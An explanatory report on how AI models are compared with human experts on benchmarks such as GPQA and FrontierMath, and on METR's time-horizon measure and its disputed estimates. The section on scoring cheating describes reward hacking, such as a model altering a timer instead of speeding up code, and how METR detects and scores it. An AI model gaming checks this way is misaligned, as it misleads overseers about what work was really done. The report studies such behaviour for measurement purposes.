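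The tournament also tested a simple rule that extended each current trend, and individual forecasters did not beat it across the 38 resolved questions. Many of those questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such a rule predicts well. The rule would have done poorly on MATH in 2021, when there was hardly any trend to extend.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 have not yet been resolved. Some of them concern the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that a mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon looked clearly too low by early March.

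## How experts were tested for comparison with models, 2023 to 2026

The expert score for MMLU was an estimate, and each human score for MATH came from one person. As models approached the level of trained specialists, benchmark designers began paying groups of specialists to take the tests. They had to decide whom to recruit, how much to pay, how long to allow, which tools to permit and how many questions to give each person. They also had to choose whether to report the average score, the best person's score or the share of questions that at least one person answered correctly. GPQA, the best-known test of this kind, has four expert scores, ranging from 65% to 81.2%.

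### GPQA and its four expert scores

GPQA, published in 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled non-experts from other fields then answered each question. The non-experts could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. The specialists earned almost $100 an hour, the non-experts could win large bonuses for correct answers, and the whole set cost about $120,000 to make.

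*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives GPQA scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, where guessing would earn 25%. GPQA's designers reviewed the 35% of cases where experts disagreed with the answer key and found that in a quarter of them the expert had recognised their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the expert figure to about 74%. The 65% is the better estimate of what a specialist scores, while the 74% estimates the share of questions with an answer that specialists accept.

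Most leaderboards use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The original experts scored 81.2% on this subset, and the non-experts scored 21.9%. Both figures are biased because the designers chose the questions using these same people's answers.

A question entered Diamond only if non-experts did badly on it and either both experts answered correctly or one did and the other made a clear mistake. "Sanity Checks" mentions only the case where both were correct, which would make the expert score 100% by construction. If both experts' answers count equally, a score of 81.2% means that both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one on the other 38%, since 62 + 38/2 = 81.

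According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question was kept only if at most one of three non-experts answered it correctly, so non-experts could not score above 33.3%, whatever they knew. If all three had guessed among the four options, the chance that none was right would be (3/4)³ = 27/64, and the chance that exactly one was right would be 3 × 1/4 × (3/4)² = 27/64. Because these outcomes are equally likely, guessers would average half a correct answer out of three on the kept questions, or 16.7%, well below the 25% expected without selection. The actual non-experts scored 21.9%, which is higher than guessing would have produced under the same rule.

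Selection could account for the whole drop from 34% to 21.9%. If each non-expert had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, the same calculation gives 20.2% on the questions kept. A new group with the same ability would still score 34% on them. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a new group would probably score between 21.9% and 34%.

For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. Their score is usually quoted as 69.7%, a figure that insidejob's leaderboard *GPQA Diamond* (2026) still uses. This is 11.5 points below the original expert score. Some drop would be expected, because the original experts' answers helped decide which questions were included and the new experts' answers did not. The new experts may also have been less motivated or less well matched to the questions. OpenAI doesn't state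 in the text how many experts there were, what they were paid or how long they had.

OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%, and the company called it the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark. If the experts gave one answer to each question and the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for o1's 7.6-point lead runs from about −1 to 16. Its scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI's text gives no human scores by subject, so readers can't tell whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry. The company claimed only that o1 was better at some problems that someone with a PhD would be expected to solve.

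OpenAI's o1 did not reach the original expert score of 81.2%, but o3, released in April 2025, scored 84.1% in Vals AI's tests. The choice between two expert scores for the same questions therefore moves the date of parity by about seven months.

The choice of expert score no longer affects the comparison with the best models. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. That page still lists 65% as the expert score on Diamond, although the figure comes from the unfiltered questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also concludes that it is saturated.

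### Answer formats in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but the skills it tests could help someone misuse a virus, so AI companies have used it in safety evaluations. In SecureBio's recommended format, the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list, with no partial credit.

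The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions. Beam, the model it describes, scored 52% and tied for third among 13 models.

Virologists could know a good deal of virology and still score 21.1%. On a question with five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 73% of the time would get all five right on 0.73⁵ = 21% of questions, if the judgements were independent. Someone guessing would score about 3%, because there are 31 ways to select at least one of the five. If exactly one statement were correct and the test-taker had to choose it, someone guessing would score 20%.

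OpenAI used that easier, single-answer format in its report on o3. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in it, which suggested no progress. In SecureBio's format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling, and a forecaster who saw only those scores would have missed the difference between the models.

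Testing experts and models in different formats can also exaggerate a model's lead. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added them. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had answered in a harder format than Gemini, which Reed and colleagues note beside their chart.

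SecureBio's newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has a different problem. Each expert biologist answered only questions chosen to fit their speciality, while models answer the whole set. SecureBio says a score of 31% exceeds the experts' median. Tailoring the questions makes a model's lead more impressive, but it also means the two scores come from different mixtures of questions. A fairer comparison would be to score the model on each expert's subset and count how many experts it beats.

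Models also refuse to answer some questions about pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* recommends considering accuracy on answered questions alongside the raw score and the refusal rate. Excluding refusals could overstate the accuracy of a model that refuses the hardest questions, while counting them as errors could understate its knowledge.

### Teams, tools and time in mathematics and engineering

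Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 March 2025 to obtain a human baseline for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes about 40 participants, either exceptional undergraduates or specialists with graduate training, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

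The average team solved 19% of the problems (about 4.4), and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% (five). The teams together solved 35% (eight), counting every problem that at least one of them got right. Because the test was so short, the model's lead over the average team was less than one problem.

Neither human figure is ideal for forecasting. The average is low partly because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced areas. The combined figure is too favourable to the humans because it counts eight attempts at each problem for them and only one for the model. A real group of 40 people would also have to recognise which team had the right answer. Epoch AI estimates in its write-up that the human level on these problems is 20–30%.

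The contest rules may also have lowered the percentages. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. A team competing for a prize therefore had reason to spend time on a hard problem even if it could have solved two easier ones instead.

The contest problems were harder than FrontierMath as a whole. About 70% were at research level, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch's writer adjusted for this by weighting the results at each difficulty level by that level's share of the full benchmark.

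| Who solved the problems | Contest result | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| At least one of eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% |

The last row shows the adjustment is unreliable. On the full benchmark, o4-mini scored 19%, about half the adjusted figure, perhaps because the contest's easier problems were unusually easy for their difficulty level. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor, the human range would be 15–27% rather than 30–52%.

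That uncertainty affects whether a forecast came true. Epoch's writer suggested a human baseline of 30–50% and expected AI to exceed it unambiguously by the end of 2025. The record by then was 40.7%, in the middle of the suggested range but well above the lower baseline. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks.

The human participants would probably have done better with more time. A team of five had about 59 person-minutes per problem, and participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

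On RE-Bench, the machine-learning engineering benchmark, AI agents outscored experts under short time limits but fell behind under longer ones. Epoch's writer says that in machine-learning tasks, AI performance levels off while people continue to improve. In an invented example, an agent scores 0.4 after an hour and then stops improving, while experts gain 0.1 an hour. The agent leads for the first four hours and the experts lead after that. A claim of parity on such a test therefore has to include the number of hours.

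That also applies to the record of 1.13 from the end of 2025. The date when agents match experts over a short period is a poor predictor of when they will do so over a working day or a week. Researchers who time people on software tasks use that length of time as their main measurement.

### What developers report about their experts

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed AI researchers' human baselines and proposed a checklist for reporting them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their work on recurring problems. Samples are often small, recruitment can produce an unrepresentative group, and developers sometimes call a model "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. Wei's group also recommends doing a power calculation before the test to work out how many people are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

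The word "expert" can cover people with very different experience. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compares them with PhD-level experts in its trends report. People with doctorates have research training, but they may never have done the procedure in the question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of good reporting that describes its experts in much more detail. The example lists 15 experts, broken down by field, and states how many had worked in high-containment laboratories. It also says that 13 of them were based in the United States and that few had direct experience of weapons development.

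STREAM has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, from the relevance of the test to the interpretation of the result. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. For a human baseline, the minimum is to state the number of participants and their qualifications, and full credit also requires explaining how the evaluators recruited them. A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. The information has to be in the model report, even if another organisation tested the participants.

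Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. None of the three reports included an example question, full details of how the evaluators had prompted and equipped the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

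Individual tests did worse than that total suggests. The best-documented test in each report met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude, and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The standard came out after these reports, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and his two co-authors helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

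A high STREAM score means that a test is described in enough detail for readers to judge it, not that the test is good. A developer could earn full credit for describing a baseline from three badly chosen people. Still, many of the details developers leave out would take only a sentence or two to add, and without them readers can't tell whether a model has outperformed leading virologists or a few biology graduates.

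### How many experts are enough

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge that testing people is slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions, because researchers need ethics approval and have to recruit and coordinate participants. Their proposal to test people working with AI would require even more human time. They suggest using cheap automated tests for screening and keeping studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They also consider simulating participants with AI, but warn that such simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, biases and the variety of real people, all of which a human baseline should capture.

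In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) expect the cost to rise ever faster. A question separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to their level, and fewer people can write such questions as models improve. They assume this acceleration in their mathematical model rather than deriving it. They support the assumption with data on more than a thousand professionals from the labour platform micro1, where work that depends on expert judgement pays more.

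The expense looks smaller when spread over the life of a benchmark. GPQA's $120,000 paid for the questions as well as the human scores, and Vals AI alone lists 138 results on the Diamond subset, or about $870 per result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* advertised $150 per participant and a $10,000 prize pool, which comes to about $16,000 for 40 people, before staff and other costs.

Developers can sometimes use an existing human comparison. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' work. Epoch AI recommends extending this approach to fields where people routinely judge one another's output, such as science, law and journalism. It also proposes testing models on problems that people have tried and failed to solve, which don't require recruiting a reference group. Blind comparisons of finished work usually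 take more expert time because one person has to produce the work and another has to judge it.

Whether a small sample is enough depends first on the size of the gap between the experts' and the model's scores. The table shows approximately how many independent answers are needed from each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, if the experts' long-run score is 70%.

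| Model's true score | Gap | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 7 points | 620 |
| 80% | 10 points | 290 |
| 90% | 20 points | 59 |
| 96% | 26 points | 29 |

The first row approximates the comparison between o1 and OpenAI's experts. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so one expert answer to each could not have reliably shown whether o1 or the experts scored higher. The last row approximates GPT-6 Astra's current position, where about 30 expert answers would be enough to establish its lead over experts on the test. Paying for a more precise expert score on GPQA would now waste money.

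These numbers hold only if every answer is independent, but one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 200 answers are equivalent to only 41 independent answers if five experts answer 40 questions each, but to 143 if 40 experts answer five each. It is therefore much better to recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions.

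Claims about what share of experts a model would beat require even larger samples. If a model outscores all ten experts in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of such experts who are better than the model is still 26%. If it outscores all 40 in a sample of 40, the limit falls to 7%. A sample of volunteers from one city or laboratory may be further off than either figure suggests, and recruiting more people from the same place would not correct this.

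A small human sample can also be enough for a safety decision if the model scores far below the human score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes an evaluator who decides in advance to rule out expert-level troubleshooting if a model scores below science undergraduates on a test easier than real laboratory work. If the model scores near the threshold, ten people are too few, because overestimating the human score could make a dangerous model look safe.

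## Measuring models by how long the work takes people, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from seconds to hours, then estimated the task length at which a given model fails half the time. METR calls that length the model's 50% time horizon.

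A horizon of one hour means that a model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Why hours replaced percentages

A percentage score can't measure progress once models reach the benchmark's ceiling, and scores on the harder test that replaces it don't continue the same curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no benchmark has both questions easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and questions hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that could write complex programs.

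Human working time lets researchers put tasks from different benchmarks on one scale. The scale has no maximum, so when models can do the eight-hour tasks, researchers can add longer ones. But somebody has to write those tasks and find out how long they take people.

Task length also reflects a known weakness of AI agents. METR's announcement of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with individual steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read samples of failed attempts and found that a version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32, but gave up too early in 16. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets of counts are only roughly comparable.

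### The tasks and the people who did them

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30. Software scores every task.

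METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

They also knew as little about each project as the agents did, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a repair that took a contractor an hour could take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would have predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

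For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

Failed human attempts don't affect the task's length, but a model's failed attempts all count against it. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 272 of the 558 human attempts failed, and many of those people would presumably have needed more time than the ones who succeeded. The time horizon therefore uses human time as a measure of difficulty and is based on how often the model succeeds at each level, rather than comparing people and models under the same rule.

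Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks because they had no human times for them. They counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. To pass one, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues recorded every attempt as a success or a failure and gave less weight to tasks that closely resembled others. In a family of nine similar tasks, for example, each counted for one third as much as a task with no relatives. They then fitted this curve for each model:

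p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function. If t equals h, the bracketed term is zero, so p is 50%. The equation has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks, but with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

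The 80% horizon is the value of t on the same curve at which β × (ln h − ln t) equals 1.39, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of 1.39 / ln 5 = 0.86.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. With a β of 0.86, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Probability that o3 succeeds |
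|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 75% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 34% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. Because the decline is gradual, a model can solve some tasks far beyond its horizon and fail others well below it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

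The curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. This is only approximately true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### The trend and its revision in January 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated the rate of progress by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days.

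They were more confident in that rate than in any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope of the line doesn't change if they are all too long by the same factor.

The slope does change if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, using its annotators' time estimates. The horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest repairs took, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and made later growth look too fast.

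Kwa and colleagues also checked whether progress was slower on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on them than on tidy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends in other subjects, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

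In January 2026, METR updated the task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, which had little effect on the results. The table shows estimates from before and after these changes. METR did not retest the three oldest models.

| Model | Release | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
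|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

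The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

Much of the change came from lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the original suite and 5.9 times on the new one. The models and their release dates were the same, so the difference comes from the measurement. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall.

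The faster trend also covers less time and fewer models. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of faster progress in 2024 and early 2025 but had little confidence in a separate estimate for that period, because it was based on only seven frontier models. By the end of 2025 there was more evidence for the acceleration, but the newest models' horizons were the least certain. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

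### When models reached the longest tasks

In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that looked too low by early March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast in case the recent acceleration continued. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours.

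The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't, so that METR can place the model between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Lee therefore could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

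The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model solves about half of 31 independent tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 32% to 68%. With the β of 0.86 from the o3 example, this uncertainty alone could move the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce this uncertainty only a little, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others.

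The human times were also less reliable for long tasks, because METR had measured only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks that most influenced the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, giving the model's horizon only as "at least 16 hours" and noting that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes this as the upper edge of the benchmark's range. The figure is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models of early 2025, but it gives little indication of how far ahead of Opus 4.6 it was.

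In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees that the model had exhausted the test, because the suite still has room for improvement if a model has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right about the 80% horizon. It is several times shorter than the 50% horizon and falls where METR has more tasks and better human times, so it could track progress for longer. A 99% horizon would be much harder to measure. METR says it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result.

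### How to score a model that cheats

A model can pass a task without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a program checks how fast the model's code runs, the model might alter the timer instead of improving the code. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts. Several people then review these attempts and correct the scores where necessary.

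How reviewers score cheating can change the result considerably. For example, if a model attempts a task six times, completing it honestly twice, cheating twice and failing twice, its success rate is 2/6 = 33% if cheating counts as failure, 2/4 = 50% if reviewers discard the cheating attempts, and 4/6 = 67% if cheating counts as success.

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest because the fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If all three curves had a slope (β) of 0.86, the success rates on an 11-hour task would be 50%, 83% and at least 94%. Two of the three estimates are far above 16 hours, the level beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

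Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how often a model will do the work as requested. But it can understate the model's capability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Discarding those attempts overstates capability if the model cheats mainly when it can't solve the task. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program, which can matter for safety but is a poor guide to useful work.

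Removing tasks that are easy to cheat on avoids some of these choices, and METR removed some in January. Fewer opportunities to cheat would also make the model's results more comparable with those of the people METR timed.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

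Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, though models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, which fits the chart's recent years better than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

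Newsroom America describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates. Measuring them would be very time-consuming. At the original study's success rate, three successful attempts would require about six tries. For a task lasting 167 hours, or about a month of work, those six tries could take around 1,000 hours, about 40% of the time METR's contractors spent on the whole original suite.

Estimating how long tasks take people is cheaper than timing them, but a consistent error in the estimates would distort the trend. Suppose that horizons have doubled six times in two years, or once every four months. If the estimates for the longest tasks are all double the true times, the newest models will appear to have gained a seventh doubling, which shortens the apparent doubling time to 3.4 months. Random errors distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,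 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Long tasks are also hard to design because METR requires each one to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A suitable task might be debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

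### Projecting a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, and their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become productive after about that long. They also cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for any task would necessarily exceed human performance at work such as founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Their own forecast was narrower than Ngo's claim, covering only software tasks at a 50% success rate.

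The calculation can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the horizon reaches 167 hours after about 52 months, in mid-2029. If each takes four months, it gets there in August 2027, and if each takes 89 days, in December 2026.

The table also gives the dates for an 80% success rate, assuming that the 80% horizon remains one-fifth of the 50% horizon, which adds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings. The last two columns show the 50% horizon predicted at each rate for dates in 2026.

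| Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success | Predicted for February 2026 | Predicted for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Mid-2029 | Late 2030 | 3.3 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 months | August 2027 | May 2028 | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 89 days | December 2026 | July 2027 | 17 hours | 44 hours |

The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February is between the predictions for doubling times of four months and 89 days, and its interval includes both. Even the interval's lower end, about five hours, is above the 3.3 hours expected at the original rate. The result for Mythos Preview also points to faster growth, since a doubling time of seven months would have produced a horizon of about four hours by the day METR added the model to the chart.

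The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary so much with how its cheating is scored that they fit almost any of these forecasts. At 11 hours, the model would be behind the four-month trend. At 71 hours, it would be ahead of even the 89-day trend, and at more than 270 hours it would have passed the one-month mark in June 2026. With a range this wide, choosing a trend curve cannot settle when models reach that mark.

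The starting point affects the projected date less. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which is less than one doubling on either side of the estimate. An error that large would shift the date by about six months if horizons double every seven months, and by less than three months if they double every 89 days.

The choice of human workers matters more. If the difference between contractors and maintainers on METR's own software also holds for much longer tasks, a task that takes a contractor 167 hours would take someone who knows the project 9 to 33 hours. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's scale could then have an even chance of completing work that takes an experienced employee one to four working days.

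## Disputes over the time-horizon estimates and over which curve to extend, 2025 to 2026

Depending on the doubling time, models would reach a one-month time horizon between December 2026 and mid-2029. All these dates assume that METR measured each model's horizon correctly and horizons will keep growing exponentially. Since early 2026, statisticians, business-school researchers, bloggers and METR's own staff have questioned both assumptions.

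### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the fix lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's program finds the horizon h and steepness β that make a model's successes and failures most probable, but it had mistakenly subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a curve from following noise. Here the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

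*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that this tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. Strong models have been tested mostly on tasks shorter than their horizons, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its success rate falls to 50% at 10 hours with a β of 0.86 and at 11.3 hours with a β of 0.80.

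Alexander Barry, who wrote the note, also tested choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. When Barry changed its results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this added successes. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and dropped faster on long ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

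This happens because one curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit both the easy and the hard tasks. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) had already acknowledged that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon and that a more flexible curve would be better.

The table shows how much each choice lowers the 50% horizon. The last column gives the resulting delay in a forecast that starts from the lower figure and assumes the horizon doubles every four months.

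| Change to the analysis | Reduction in the 50% horizon | Delay in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the March correction) | Up to 20% for recent models | Up to 1.3 months |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% for recent models | Up to 2.5 months |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 40% for Opus 4.6 | 3 months |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% for recent models | 0.6 to 0.9 months |
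| Correcting for noise in the human times | About 30%, possibly 0–60% | 2 months, possibly 0 to 5 |

The reductions overlap, so they can't be added together. Barry found that reasonable alternative modelling choices usually gave estimates within METR's confidence intervals, which were already very wide. He considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any modelling choice, since it often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

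A model may have seen the answers to the published tasks. Most of Opus 4.6's advantage on these tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. It had a 100% success rate on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the difference simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the results.

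In December 2025, shash42 (2025) had warned about this in *How to game the METR plot*, noting that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that included the time horizons of that year's best models. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. The objection is therefore stronger against a single company's latest score than against the long trend.

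### Noise in the human times, and whose time counts

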